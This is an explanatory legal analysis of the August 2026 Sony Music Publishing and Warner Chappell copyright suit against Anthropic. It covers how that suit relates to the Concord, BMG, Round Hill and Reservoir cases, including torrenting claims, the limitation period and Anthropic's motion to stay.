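# How the Sony and Warner Chappell Suit Relates to the Other Music Publisher Cases Against Anthropic

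## The five publisher suits and the court that has them

On 28 August 2026 Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music, the song-publishing arms of two of the three major music companies, sued Anthropic in federal court in California. Anthropic is the San Francisco company that makes Claude, a family of AI language models. The publishers also sued two of its founders, Benjamin Mann and chief executive Dario Amodei. The publishers' *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) is 48 pages long and names 35 affiliated companies as plaintiffs. The plaintiffs allege that the defendants took lyrics and sheet music from pirate book collections, licensed lyric websites and other sources without a licence, and used them to build Claude.

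When Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued Anthropic, it already faced four suits from other music publishers. Universal, Concord and ABKCO had brought two, BMG a third, and Round Hill Music a fourth only eleven days earlier, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Now Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic* (2026). The law firm Oppenheim + Zebrak leads the Universal group's two suits and the new one. All five cases are in the US District Court for the Northern District of California and concern much the same conduct. The publishers' reasons for suing separately, and how far a ruling in one suit will settle the others, depend on which songs, claims and defendants each suit covers and on how the court handles the suits together.

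### What a music publisher owns

A commercially released song usually carries at least two copyrights, one for the musical composition (the words and notes) and one for the sound recording (a particular performance of that composition). Publishers deal in compositions, while record labels deal in recordings. Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* points out that one song can expose an AI company to several lawsuits because different people can own the different parts.

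The publishers' suits concern musical compositions, not sound recordings. The lyrics matter most because Claude works mainly in text, though the pirated books at issue also contained sheet music.

A publisher gets its rights by agreement with the songwriter or from an earlier publisher, and often controls only a share of a song. It earns money by licensing songs, for example to companies that print songbooks and to lyric websites such as MusixMatch and LyricFind, which pay to display the words and sell advertising beside them. The publisher typically splits this income with the songwriter. US law gives the copyright owner several separate exclusive rights, among them the rights to copy the work, make new works derived from it, distribute copies and display it publicly. A plaintiff can therefore make separate claims that a company downloaded a lyric, passed copies of it to strangers, and later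 showed it to a customer.

Licensed lyrics normally appear with the song's title, the songwriters' names and a copyright notice, which are known legally as copyright management information (CMI). Knowingly removing CMI to hide or assist infringement can violate a separate federal law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music say Anthropic did this when it "cleaned" web pages for training with software that keeps a page's main text and drops its footer.

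### The authors' case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Much of what the publishers allege about piracy first came out in a class action that a group of authors brought over the pirated books Anthropic had collected. The evidence showed that Mann downloaded at least five million books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate collection, in June 2021. Anthropic employees downloaded at least two million more from Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), another pirate collection, in July 2022.

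They did it by torrenting, which means downloading through the file-sharing system BitTorrent. BitTorrent breaks a file into pieces and spreads them among many users. A user's computer normally starts sending each piece to others as soon as it arrives, so people who download a file also help to distribute it. A copyright owner has separate rights over copying and distribution, so one download can infringe both.

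Anthropic's defence was fair use, the rule in US law that permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it puts the work to a new purpose;
- the nature of the work;
- how much of it the copier took;
- the effect on the market for the work.

Judge William Alsup ruled on that defence in June 2025 on summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial when no important fact is really in dispute. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, he judged each use of the books separately. He found that copying books to train language models was fair use, with every fair-use factor except the nature of the books favouring Anthropic. Buying printed books, scanning them and throwing away the paper was also fair use. Keeping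 pirated books in a permanent, general-purpose library was not, and all four factors went against the company. Alsup left damages for a trial, but in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, which Axios calls the largest copyright settlement in US history.

The music publishers apparently learned of the torrenting only from Alsup's rulings. They told their own judge so, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026), an item on a website that follows copyright suits against AI companies. The ruling also let anyone whose work appeared in LibGen or PiLiMi cite a federal judge on who had downloaded the books, when, and how many. The case made internal documents public as well, including a message in which Mann described LibGen as "sketchy AF". Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell take the core of their piracy account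 from this record, including the number of books.

Anthropic relies on *Bartz* too, for its holding on training. But the music publishers allege that Claude reproduces their lyrics, whereas the *Bartz* plaintiffs never alleged that it gave users copies of their books.

### From Nashville to San Jose

The oldest of the five suits, *Concord I*, began in Nashville, not California. Universal, Concord and ABKCO filed it in October 2023 over lyrics to about 500 songs. Anthropic argued that the Tennessee court had no authority over the company and was the wrong place to sue it, and asked the court to dismiss the case or, failing that, transfer it. The publishers opposed this with exhibits that included LinkedIn posts, Claude's sign-up page and a set of Tennessee prompts from a public dataset, apparently to show that Anthropic did business in the state.

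They had also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order restraining Anthropic while the case went on, and in 2024 they filed a motion asking for the status of that request. Judge Waverly D. Crenshaw Jr. signed an opinion on 24 June 2024, and the case file reached California two days later, according to Justia's docket for *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2024). The case went first to Laurel Beeler in San Francisco and is now before Judge Eumi K. Lee in the court's San Jose division.

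Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell avoided any such dispute by suing where Anthropic has its headquarters and where, they say, Amodei and Mann live.

*Concord I* is the furthest along. In March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Lee for summary judgment on 499 songs. They want her to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics both by training Claude on them and through its outputs, and that fair use excuses neither, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) describes the company's own motion in April, which argues that the training is fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear in Claude's answers. Lee heard argument for a full day on 21 October, which Law360 covered in *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use,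 Judge Says*. Fair use came up again at a hearing on 30 October, which Law360 covered in *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

In August 2025 the Universal group tried to add BitTorrent claims to its first suit. The judge refused on 8 October, so the publishers filed a second suit, *Concord II*, on 28 January 2026. Unlike the first, it names Amodei and Mann as well as the company. Its current version covers 20,517 works.

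On 4 November 2026 the judge in *Concord II* dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, as Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports. A motion to dismiss asks a judge to reject a claim because the facts alleged, even if true, would not break the law, and the defendants filed such motions against only some of the claims. Amodei challenged the claim that he had infringed directly by torrenting, but not the claim of contributory infringement, which means knowingly causing or helping someone else to infringe. Anthropic challenged the claims about Claude's outputs and about CMI, but not the torrenting claim against the company, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026). The torrenting claim against Anthropic therefore very probably survives.

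BMG sued in March 2026 over 493 compositions and has since amended its complaint. On 13 October, Anthropic moved to dismiss BMG's DMCA claim and its claim about lyrics in the outputs of newer Claude models. Judge Lee will hear that motion on 24 February 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026). BMG and Round Hill have different lawyers from the other plaintiffs, according to Hong's *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* (2026).

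| Suit | Plaintiffs | Lawyers | Defendants | Songs | Main accusation | Present stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concord I*, October 2023, No. 5:24-cv-03811 | Universal, Concord and ABKCO publishers | Oppenheim + Zebrak | Anthropic | About 500 | Training Claude on lyrics and reproducing them in its outputs | Both sides seek summary judgment; hearings on 21 and 30 October 2026 |
| *Concord II*, 28 January 2026, No. 5:26-cv-00880 | The same group | Oppenheim + Zebrak | Anthropic, Amodei, Mann | 20,517 | Torrenting books of lyrics and sheet music; also Claude's outputs and CMI removal | Some claims dismissed on 4 November 2026, with permission to amend |
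| BMG, March 2026, No. 26-cv-02334 | BMG Rights Management | Other counsel | Anthropic | 493 | Infringing lyrics, including in Claude's outputs; a DMCA claim | Partial motion to dismiss; hearing on 24 February 2027 |
| Round Hill, 17 August 2026, No. 26-cv-08505 | Round Hill Music | Other counsel | Anthropic | — | Infringing its compositions | Complaint filed |
| Sony/Warner, 28 August 2026, No. 5:26-cv-09217 | Sony Music Publishing, Warner Chappell Music and affiliates | Oppenheim + Zebrak; Pryor Cashman | Anthropic, Amodei, Mann | Tens of thousands | Torrenting books of lyrics and sheet music; also training, outputs and CMI removal | Complaint filed |

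Press reports differ widely on the size of the Sony/Warner suit. The Reuters report *Sony, Warner Music sue Anthropic over songs used in AI training* (Brittain, 2026) mentions hundreds of pirated lyrics, while Axios mentions tens of thousands of compositions. Both figures have a basis in lists attached to the complaint. Exhibit A identifies the "hundreds or more" songs in the torrented books, and Exhibit B lists the tens of thousands that the publishers say Anthropic used in training. The publishers describe both lists as illustrative and plan to ask the court's permission to add to them.

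A sixth suit followed on 21 October 2026, when Reservoir Media and two British affiliates sued Anthropic in the same court over 853 compositions, including songs by Joni Mitchell and Johnny Cash. They too point to the torrenting described in *Bartz*, and they list the Concord and BMG suits as related to theirs, according to PayAuthors' *Independent publisher Reservoir sues Anthropic over lyrics to 853 songs* (2026).

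### Related, coordinated and consolidated cases

Courts call cases "related" when their parties or events overlap enough that one judge should hear them all. That judge has to learn the facts only once, and conflicting rulings are less likely. Each case still has its own file, schedule and judgment.

Coordination goes a step further by matching the suits' timetables and letting the parties share evidence, though the suits stay separate. Consolidation joins the suits themselves, either entirely or for a single purpose, such as gathering evidence, arguing a motion or holding a trial.

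Whether the cases are related, coordinated or consolidated affects how Mann would testify. He is a defendant in both *Concord II* and the Sony/Warner suit, and lawyers in both will want to question him under oath about LibGen. If the cases are only related, each team can question him on its own schedule, with the same judge settling any disputes. If they are coordinated, he might be questioned in one session that counts in both cases. If the judge consolidated them for trial, one jury would hear him once and decide both sets of claims.

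A judge can also issue a stay, an order that pauses a case. If several suits depend on the same legal question, she may stay the later ones until she has decided it in the first. This saves work for the court and the defendant, but the later plaintiffs have to wait for a decision in a case they may have had no part in arguing.

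## Why Sony and Warner Chappell filed their own suit

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music do not explain in their complaint why they sued separately from the other publishers, or why they waited until August 2026. Brittain reported that their spokespeople and a lawyer for them did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment three days after the filing. Anthropic called the case the "third lawsuit from the same lawyers" and accused them of recycling old allegations, according to Fortune (2026). The copyright statute, the court's rules and the history of the earlier suits explain part of the publishers' decision, but the rest must be inferred.

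On the documented facts, Sony and Warner Chappell have a good case for filing their own suit. No other publisher could have recovered anything for their songs. The deadline for adding parties to *Concord I* had passed almost 21 months before they sued, and when the Universal group tried to enlarge that case anyway, Anthropic successfully objected. Having kept new songs out of that case, Anthropic is poorly placed to complain about a separate suit over more songs. The argument for suing separately is weaker with respect to *Concord II*, which was still taking shape in August 2026.

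### Only a song's owner can sue over it

Under section 501(b) of the US Copyright Act, only the owner of an exclusive right can sue for infringement of that right, and only over infringements that happen while they own it. Universal cannot sue over a song that Sony Music Publishing alone controls, even if Anthropic copied it from the same pirated songbook as one of Universal's songs, so Sony would get no money if Universal won.

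Copyright owners can sometimes collect money without suing if someone else brings a class action. Authors who had never sued shared in the *Bartz* settlement this way. The Universal group sued only on its own behalf, so Sony and Warner Chappell had to join that suit or file their own if they wanted damages.

Ownership explains why Sony and Warner Chappell had to sue, but not why they sued separately from the other publishers. Competing companies with separate catalogues can share a complaint, as the plaintiffs in the Sony/Warner suit do. Universal, Concord and ABKCO are also separate businesses, and they have sued together twice.

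### How the piracy claim ended up outside *Concord I*

In August 2024, just after the authors filed *Bartz*, Anthropic asked the court to treat that case and *Concord I* as related. The Universal group objected, arguing that the authors were suing over pirated book collections, whereas its own lyrics had come from web crawls, YouTube, social media and licensed lyric sites. The court denied Anthropic's request. It then gave the publishers until 2 December 2024 to amend their complaint or add parties, and they did neither by that date, according to Anthropic's *Defendant's Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to File Second Amended Complaint* (2025).

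On 17 July 2025 Judge Alsup certified the authors' class in *Bartz*, and his opinion described the torrenting in detail. The Universal group went back to Judge Lee on 11 August. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to File Second Amended Complaint* (2025), the publishers asked to make three changes:

- add the BitTorrent downloads to their existing claims of copying;
- add a new claim that Anthropic had distributed their songs by uploading them;
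- add the songs in the torrented books to the list of works in the case.

Sony and Warner Chappell had not yet received Anthropic's own catalogue of what it took, so they relied on outside sources such as *The Atlantic* magazine's search tool for LibGen. They counted well over a thousand pieces of sheet music, songbooks and other lyric books in LibGen, including the sheet music for "Tiny Dancer" and a Katy Perry songbook.

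Because the deadline had passed, the publishers had to show "good cause" under Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Judges decide that mainly by asking whether the party was diligent. They apply Rule 15's more lenient standard for amendments only if the party was diligent.

The publishers blamed Anthropic for the delay. In March 2024 they had asked it in writing to identify and describe every dataset used to train Claude. Anthropic answered in April and revised its answer in August and December, without mentioning BitTorrent. The last revision arrived on 20 December, after the deadline. Concord Music Group and its fellow plaintiffs filed their motion less than four weeks after Alsup's opinion came out.

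Anthropic replied that the publishers had known enough about the piracy allegations for a year. The authors had named LibGen in their complaint in August 2024, and the publishers had cited those paragraphs when they opposed relating the cases. Anthropic had also handed over dozens of documents that mentioned the pirate collections, and the publishers had quoted one of them in their own complaint in April 2025. Anthropic said it had answered the question about datasets by naming the three sources most likely to contain lyrics, and that nobody had objected for nearly eight months. With eight weeks left to gather evidence, the publishers wanted three months just to identify the extra songs, possibly thousands. Anthropic called this a "bait and switch" and said the publishers had kept the piracy allegations out of the case when it suited them and now wanted them in.

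The two sides were partly arguing about different facts. The authors had alleged in 2024 that Anthropic used pirated collections and that people get such collections through BitTorrent. Those allegations gave a music publisher enough reason to search LibGen for its songbooks. They did not establish that Anthropic itself had used BitTorrent, which the publishers needed for their claim that it distributed works by uploading them. The publishers' excuse was therefore better for the distribution claim than for the extra songs.

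In September the publishers warned that if they lost, they would have to "file their new claims in a separate action", which would split closely related claims between two cases and waste the court's time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Firms Threaten Anthropic With New Suit Including Piracy Claim* (2025). A few days later Susan van Keulen, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, ordered Anthropic to give them the text and catalogue data of its LibGen and PiLiMi collections. She put off their wider request for documents about BitTorrent until Judge Lee had ruled, as PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026) records.

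Judge Lee refused the amendment at a hearing on 8 October 2025. "I don't see any diligence in terms of exploring this theory," she said, according to Miller's *Anthropic won't face US claims over shadow libraries from music publishers* (2025). PayAuthors reports that her written order gives no reasons beyond those she stated in court. She extended the deadline for gathering evidence by three weeks, to 12 November, but indicated that she was not inclined to extend it again. *No Bartz II. Judge Lee rejects Concord Music's request to amend complaint* (2025), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits, called the decision surprising and possibly a "colossal victory" for Anthropic.

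Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Does Concord Music now face claim preclusion on Anthropic's alleged bittorrenting* (2025) argued that a judgment in *Concord I* would very likely bar a later suit over the alleged torrenting, because the Universal group's complaint already covered how Anthropic had acquired its training text. Under claim preclusion, once a case ends in a final judgment on the merits, the same parties cannot sue again on the same cause of action, even on grounds they never raised.

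Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026) reports that the publishers put the piracy claim into *Concord II* anyway. They described the infringements in the new suit as distinct from those in *Concord I*, which they need to show if Anthropic raises preclusion.

*Concord I* has narrowed. Two days before the October hearing, Judge Lee let the publishers proceed with claims that Anthropic was responsible when users got Claude to produce lyrics, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Piracy claims can't be added to music publishers' copyright case against Anthropic*. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music v. Anthropic I Second Amended Complaint* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the publishers had voluntarily dropped those claims and filed a shorter complaint.

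Sony and Warner Chappell had little chance of joining that case. Judge Lee had refused to let the existing plaintiffs add songs even while they were still gathering evidence. By August 2026 that stage was long over and both sides had asked for summary judgment. The two new plaintiff groups would have had to show a good reason for trying to add tens of thousands of songs and two more defendants so late.

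### Whether they could have joined *Concord II*

*Concord II* was seven months old when Sony and Warner Chappell sued, and the parties were still settling which claims and defences it would contain. By early April, the Universal group had amended its complaint to cover newer Claude models and revise its contributory infringement claim, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026). Mann had filed an answer admitting that he discussed LibGen with Amodei and that Amodei approved the download. Sony and Warner Chappell quote that answer in their own complaint, so their lawyers were clearly following the case.

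Rule 20 lets several plaintiffs sue together if their claims arise from the same event or series of events and share at least one question of law or fact. The torrenting claims easily meet this test because they concern the same two downloads, and a court would have to decide in both cases what Mann did and what Amodei approved. The claims about training and outputs also share many questions, though the publishers would have to prove ownership and copying separately for each song.

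The usual way for Sony and Warner Chappell to join the Universal group's case would have been for the group to amend its complaint again and add them as plaintiffs. That would have required the group's agreement and either Anthropic's written consent or Judge Lee's permission.

Outsiders can also ask to join a case under Rule 24, which is called intervention. A court must let them in if a federal statute gives them an unconditional right to intervene, or if the outcome could in practice harm an interest of theirs that the existing parties do not adequately protect. Sony and Warner Chappell would have struggled to show such harm, because a judgment about Universal's songs leaves their own rights intact. Section 501(b) requires courts to admit anyone with an interest in a copyright already at issue, but that would have helped only with songs the two groups own jointly. For the rest, they would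 have needed the judge's permission, which she may give when the newcomer's claim shares a question with the existing case. She must consider whether letting them in would delay the case or prejudice the existing parties.

Judge Lee might have agreed. The case was at an early stage, and she has since allowed the Universal group to amend again. But Anthropic could have repeated most of its 2025 argument. Adding tens of thousands of songs to a case covering 20,517 would have at least roughly doubled its size, and Anthropic had already complained that the publishers struggled to document their rights to 499 songs.

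A separate suit gave Sony and Warner Chappell more control than a shared one might have. They could choose their own songs and, with the court's permission, add more later without another publisher's agreement. They could also decide which claims to press and which to drop, as the Universal group did when it retreated from its claims about Claude's users. In a combined case, if the judge decided to try a sample of the works first, the sample might have included few of theirs.

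The biggest advantage of a separate suit may be that Sony and Warner Chappell can settle, or refuse to, without disrupting anyone else's case. Co-plaintiffs can settle separately, but they share a schedule and usually a trial, and one that refuses to settle can lose the others shortly before the trial starts. Sony, Warner Chappell and Universal also compete for songwriters and licensing income, so each has reason to want its own price and terms.

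Filing separately could also spare Sony and Warner Chappell the time and money of a case where preclusion is in dispute. They were never parties to *Concord I*, so Anthropic would find it hard to argue that a judgment there barred their torrenting claim. Joining *Concord II* would not by itself have removed that protection, because courts apply preclusion to each plaintiff separately, but it would have put them in a case where the issue could be argued at length.

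It is less clear how much independence Sony and Warner Chappell have, because Oppenheim + Zebrak leads both cases. The firm knows the evidence and can reuse its work, which reduces the cost of a separate suit. It also owes duties to both sets of clients, whose interests may differ if Anthropic offers to settle with only one. Sony and Warner Chappell hired a second firm, Pryor Cashman, and the Universal group has additional firms. The two publishers most likely stayed out of *Concord II* to keep control of their songs and any settlement, but no public document confirms this.

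### The three-year limit

Under section 507(b) of the Copyright Act, a copyright owner has three years to sue after a claim accrues. Sony and Warner Chappell sued more than five years after Mann downloaded LibGen, so whether they are too late depends on when the three years began.

| Possible starting point | Date | Three years later | Still open on 28 August 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mann downloads LibGen | June 2021 | June 2024 | No |
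| Anthropic employees download PiLiMi | July 2022 | July 2025 | No |
| Anthropic releases Claude to the public | March 2023 | March 2026 | No |
| The Universal group files *Concord I* | 18 October 2023 | October 2026 | Yes, by about seven weeks |
| The authors file *Bartz* | 19 August 2024 | August 2027 | Yes |
| Alsup describes the torrenting in his class ruling | 17 July 2025 | July 2028 | Yes |

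Federal courts in California have long used a "discovery rule," which starts the three-year period for suing when the owner learned of the infringement or, with reasonable diligence, should have. If the period ran from the infringement itself, the torrenting claims would have expired before the publishers sued. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the discovery rule is right, but in *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024) it assumed so and held that an owner who sues in time under the rule can recover for old infringements as well as recent ones. Warner Chappell, the defendant in that case, argued unsuccessfully for a three-year cap on damages and now stands to benefit from the decision.

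Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music appear to have written their complaint with this in mind. They allege that the defendants took several steps to conceal the infringement and are still hiding important details. They also rely on the *Bartz* record, which supports the argument that they could not have known about the infringement much earlier.

Anthropic's own brief of August 2025 also helps Sony and Warner Chappell. In it, Anthropic argued that the Universal group had been on notice of the torrenting "since at least August 2024", when the authors filed *Bartz*. If the same date applied to Sony and Warner Chappell, they would have had until August 2027 to sue. To defeat their torrenting claims as untimely, Anthropic would have to show that they should have known about the torrenting at least a year before *Bartz*.

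The complaint cites a December 2021 research paper in which, the publishers say, Anthropic admitted training on The Pile, a public dataset that includes a collection of pirated books called Books3. Anthropic could argue that a careful publisher would have investigated the company's sources from then on, and could point to Judge Lee's view that the Universal group had not been diligent. But she was applying a different rule to different plaintiffs, and nobody could have learned about LibGen just from knowing that Anthropic had used The Pile. The publishers have the stronger argument, at least on the torrenting.

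They are safer still on most of the claims about training. Courts treat each new act of infringement as a separate claim with its own three-year deadline. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music say that Anthropic assembles a new set of training text for every model and so infringes again each time. They list Claude models released as recently as July 2026. On that theory, only the claims over the earliest models, Claude 1 and Claude 2, clearly fall outside the deadline, and even for those the publishers could invoke the discovery rule.

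Anthropic already argues that the three-year limit bars the amended complaint of some authors who left the *Bartz* settlement to pursue their own claims, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*. The company has every reason to make the same argument against publishers who sued even later.

The limit is also a plausible reason for the timing of Sony and Warner Chappell's suit, though not an established one. *Concord I* publicly alleged in October 2023 that Claude could reproduce lyrics, so a cautious lawyer might have wanted to sue before the third anniversary of that case. Sony and Warner Chappell sued in August 2026, seven weeks before the anniversary, and Round Hill sued the same month. Reservoir, however, sued three days after the anniversary, so at least one publisher did not treat the date as a firm deadline.

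### What they gained by waiting, and the share sale

The *Bartz* disclosures explain why Sony and Warner Chappell did not bring a torrenting claim before the summer of 2025, but not why they took another thirteen months. The Universal group, which had the same lead lawyers, asked to add its own torrenting claim within weeks.

Waiting let Sony and Warner Chappell see how judges were deciding similar cases. Complete Music Update's *The Sony and Warner music publishers finally get round to suing Anthropic* (2026) calls the suit late but notes that the complaint closely follows the early rulings. Alsup had ruled against Anthropic only over piracy, so the publishers put piracy first. A different judge ruled for Meta in another authors' case but said the authors might have won with better evidence that AI output was diluting the market for their books, and the publishers included a section on AI-written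 lyrics competing with theirs. They also knew by then how much Anthropic had agreed to pay the *Bartz* authors. The delay helped them, but none of this proves that they waited on purpose.

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music may also have been negotiating licences with other AI companies. They say they have agreements that cover the use of their songs on platforms competing with Anthropic's, but they do not give the companies' names, the dates or the prices. In court, the agreements support the argument that a market for such licences exists and that Anthropic's unpaid copying harms it. They also give the publishers a commercial reason to sue, since a company that pays for lyrics may ask why its rival gets them free. It is not known whether any licensee complained or whether a new deal prompted the suit. The publishers say that Anthropic never sought a licence from them, but not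 whether they ever approached Anthropic.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public may also have influenced the date of the suit. In the complaint's first footnote, the publishers cite a *Forbes* article of 13 August 2026 about an offering expected in October at a valuation of $2 trillion. They sued fifteen days after the article appeared. A company preparing to go public has to tell investors about important lawsuits and usually wants as few as possible, so this was a good time to apply pressure. Anthropic went public on 19 November, according to the Associated Press.

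The publishers, however, cite the valuation to argue that the $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement was too small to deter a company worth so much. Their suit may not have put much pressure on the sale, given that valuation. At the maximum of $150,000 a song, 20,000 songs would cost Anthropic $3 billion, or 0.15 per cent of the $2 trillion valuation, and investors could already read about four other music publishers' suits.

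## Anthropic's case that the later suits repeat the first

Anthropic responded to the Sony/Warner suit on 31 August 2026, three days after the publishers filed it. A spokesperson said the lawyers, on their third suit against the company, were "recycling allegations from cases already before the courts", Brittain reported. The company also said it would defend itself "robustly" and that the court in *Bartz* had already held that AI training is fair use, according to Hong.

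This description is mostly accurate. Oppenheim + Zebrak did bring the two earlier suits, and the trade newsletter Complete Music Update (2026) also found the new allegations "all pretty familiar". But repetition is not a defence in itself, because each owner whose songs a company copies can sue over the same conduct. Anthropic needs a legal rule that lets a judge pause or dismiss a later suit because of an earlier one. It sought a pause in *Concord II*, and the briefs on that request contain its fullest argument that the suits repeat each other.

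### The overlap between the two *Concord* suits

On 10 March 2026, six weeks after the Universal group filed *Concord II*, Anthropic filed its *Notice of Motion and Motion to Stay* (2026), which asked Judge Lee to pause the new suit until *Concord I* was completely over. Failing that, Anthropic wanted a pause until she had ruled on summary judgment in *Concord I* and any appeal from that ruling had ended.

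Anthropic argued that *Concord II* was largely *Concord I* with more songs. Its lawyers matched four counts in the new complaint to four in the old one, often word for word:

- direct infringement, through training and outputs;
- contributory infringement, for helping Claude's users to infringe;
- vicarious infringement, for profiting from what those users did;
- removal of CMI.

Anthropic argued that *Concord I* would resolve the main legal questions in all four cases: whether training on lyrics is fair use, whether Anthropic is liable for lyrics that users get Claude to produce, and whether the company broke the DMCA. If Anthropic won on those questions, little of *Concord II* would remain except the torrenting claim. If it lost, both sides would at least know which legal standards applied.

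The publishers alleged that Anthropic torrented 714 songs and infringed 20,517 through training and outputs. In its *Reply Brief in Support of Motion to Stay* (2026), filed on 31 March, Anthropic said the torrenting allegations covered 3 per cent of the works and argued that they could not justify proceeding with the other 97 per cent.

The publishers' own figures support that percentage. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Administrative Motion to Consider Whether Cases Should Be Related* (2026), they counted 20,662 different songs in *Concord II*. Of the 714 torrented songs, 145 were already in *Concord I*, so the other 569 must be among the 20,517. That leaves 19,948 songs, or about 97 per cent, with no torrenting allegation.

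Anthropic also said the parties would have to establish, for each song, who owned it, how the rights had passed to that owner, whether it was registered, and what copy the Copyright Office held. *Concord II* has about forty times as many songs as *Concord I*. The publishers would also want to know how Anthropic trained its newer models, how those models produce answers, and how its current guardrails against reproducing lyrics work. Much of this effort would be wasted if Judge Lee then ruled for Anthropic in *Concord I*.

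The publishers responded on 24 March in Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Stay* (2026), arguing that Anthropic had exaggerated the overlap. They said that only eight of the 19 plaintiffs in *Concord II* were also in *Concord I*, that fewer than 1 per cent of the songs appeared in both, and that the new training claims concerned models from a later period. Anthropic replied that the other eleven were all corporate affiliates of the original plaintiffs, and that the legal questions mattered more than the list of parties.

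Anthropic had the stronger argument in that exchange, because whether training on lyrics is fair use depends little on which of Universal's companies owns them. The later models are a better reason to distinguish the cases, since Anthropic may have trained them differently, but a ruling on the earlier models would still be a useful guide.

The publishers had a stronger argument about torrenting. They argued that *Concord I* could not resolve those claims because Judge Lee had kept them out of that case. Even if training was fair use, in their view, downloading songbooks from a pirate site and uploading them to strangers were separate acts. They cited Judge Alsup's doubt that anyone could justify taking pirated copies of works available lawfully. Anthropic conceded the point ("Fair enough") but said that the publishers could have sued over torrenting alone and had instead chosen to add thousands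 of other songs.

In their opposition, the publishers had already called Anthropic's comparison of the 714 torrented songs with the 20,517 others "disingenuous". They had identified the 714 from public information and expected to find more once they could see Anthropic's records. The number of songs is also a poor measure of the work involved, because the evidence about who used BitTorrent and what the software uploaded is much the same for 714 songs as for several thousand.

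Judge Lee could have let the torrenting claims proceed and paused the rest, though neither side proposed this. Doing so would have spared Anthropic an expensive search through 20,000 ownership records without delaying the claims that *Concord I* could not settle.

### Who was responsible for the second suit

The publishers argued that if Anthropic had wanted efficiency, it would have let them add torrenting claims to *Concord I* in 2025. Instead, Anthropic told Judge Lee that the addition would "fundamentally transform" the case and raise issues "foreign" to it. Anthropic said that even the *Bartz* evidence would not be enough, because the authors in that case had sued over downloading, not uploading. It said it would need new experts to explain how BitTorrent works and whether Anthropic had "distributed" any particular song.

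Anthropic denied changing its position. It said it had objected to the publishers raising a new theory at the end of *Concord I* after ignoring it for a year, and that Judge Lee had agreed they were not diligent. Anthropic said the publishers could still pursue the torrenting claims, but that the efficient course now was to litigate them "separately and sequentially".

This is a coherent answer, since a claim can be too late for one case and still be a poor reason to run two cases at once. But it leaves out that in 2025 Anthropic objected to the subject of the new claims as well as their timing, and then used the same argument to resist handing over evidence about torrenting. Magistrate Judge van Keulen noted, in an order that Concord Music Group quoted, that Anthropic's "method of collection" was not at issue in *Concord I*. Torrenting evidence in *Concord II* would therefore duplicate little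 of what the parties had already gathered.

The publishers had also changed their emphasis. In September 2025 they called the old and new claims "closely related", as Bloomberg Law reported, but in February 2026 they told the court that the two suits "in many respects" arose from distinct events, and they took no position on whether to treat them as related. Anthropic argued that the cases were related. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music, Anthropic debate whether court should relate 2d lawsuit* (2026) noted the irony that if Judge Lee took both cases, the result would be very similar to the amendment she had refused.

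### When a court can pause one case for another

The leading authority is *Landis v. North American Co.*, a 1936 Supreme Court decision. Several companies had challenged a new law on utility holding companies, and the government wanted two of their suits to wait for a test case in another court. The Supreme Court said a judge can pause one suit for another even if the parties and issues are not identical. But if there is "even a fair possibility" that the pause will harm someone else, the party asking for it must show a "clear case of hardship or inequity" in having to go forward.

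The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, tells judges to weigh the harm a stay might cause, the hardship of going forward without one, and whether a stay would simplify or complicate the issues, evidence and law.

**Harm to the publishers.** The publishers said depositions in *Concord I* had shown that witnesses were already forgetting events from 2021 and 2022. They also cited the damages at stake and their request for a permanent injunction against torrenting. Anthropic replied that late payment is not a relevant harm, because a court can award interest. The publishers had not asked for a preliminary injunction in *Concord II*, and had waited more than three and a half months after Judge Lee's refusal before suing. Anthropic added that it had told staff to preserve evidence, in some cases as early as 2024.

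Anthropic was probably right that damages could cover any financial harm to the publishers. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026) reports that Judge Lee refused a preliminary injunction in *Concord I* in March 2025 because damages could make up for any harm. Anthropic's answer to the concern about fading memories was weaker, since an order to keep documents does not help a witness remember a conversation from five years ago. The publishers needed to show only a fair possibility of harm, and they probably did.

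**Hardship to Anthropic.** The publishers relied on *Lockyer v. Mirant* (2005), in which the Ninth Circuit said that having to defend a lawsuit is not enough by itself to show hardship. Anthropic argued that it faced more than the usual burden because it might have to do costly work on claims that could soon be moot, and might face inconsistent rulings. The number of songs made the costly work a serious concern, but inconsistent rulings were unlikely because Judge Lee had both cases.

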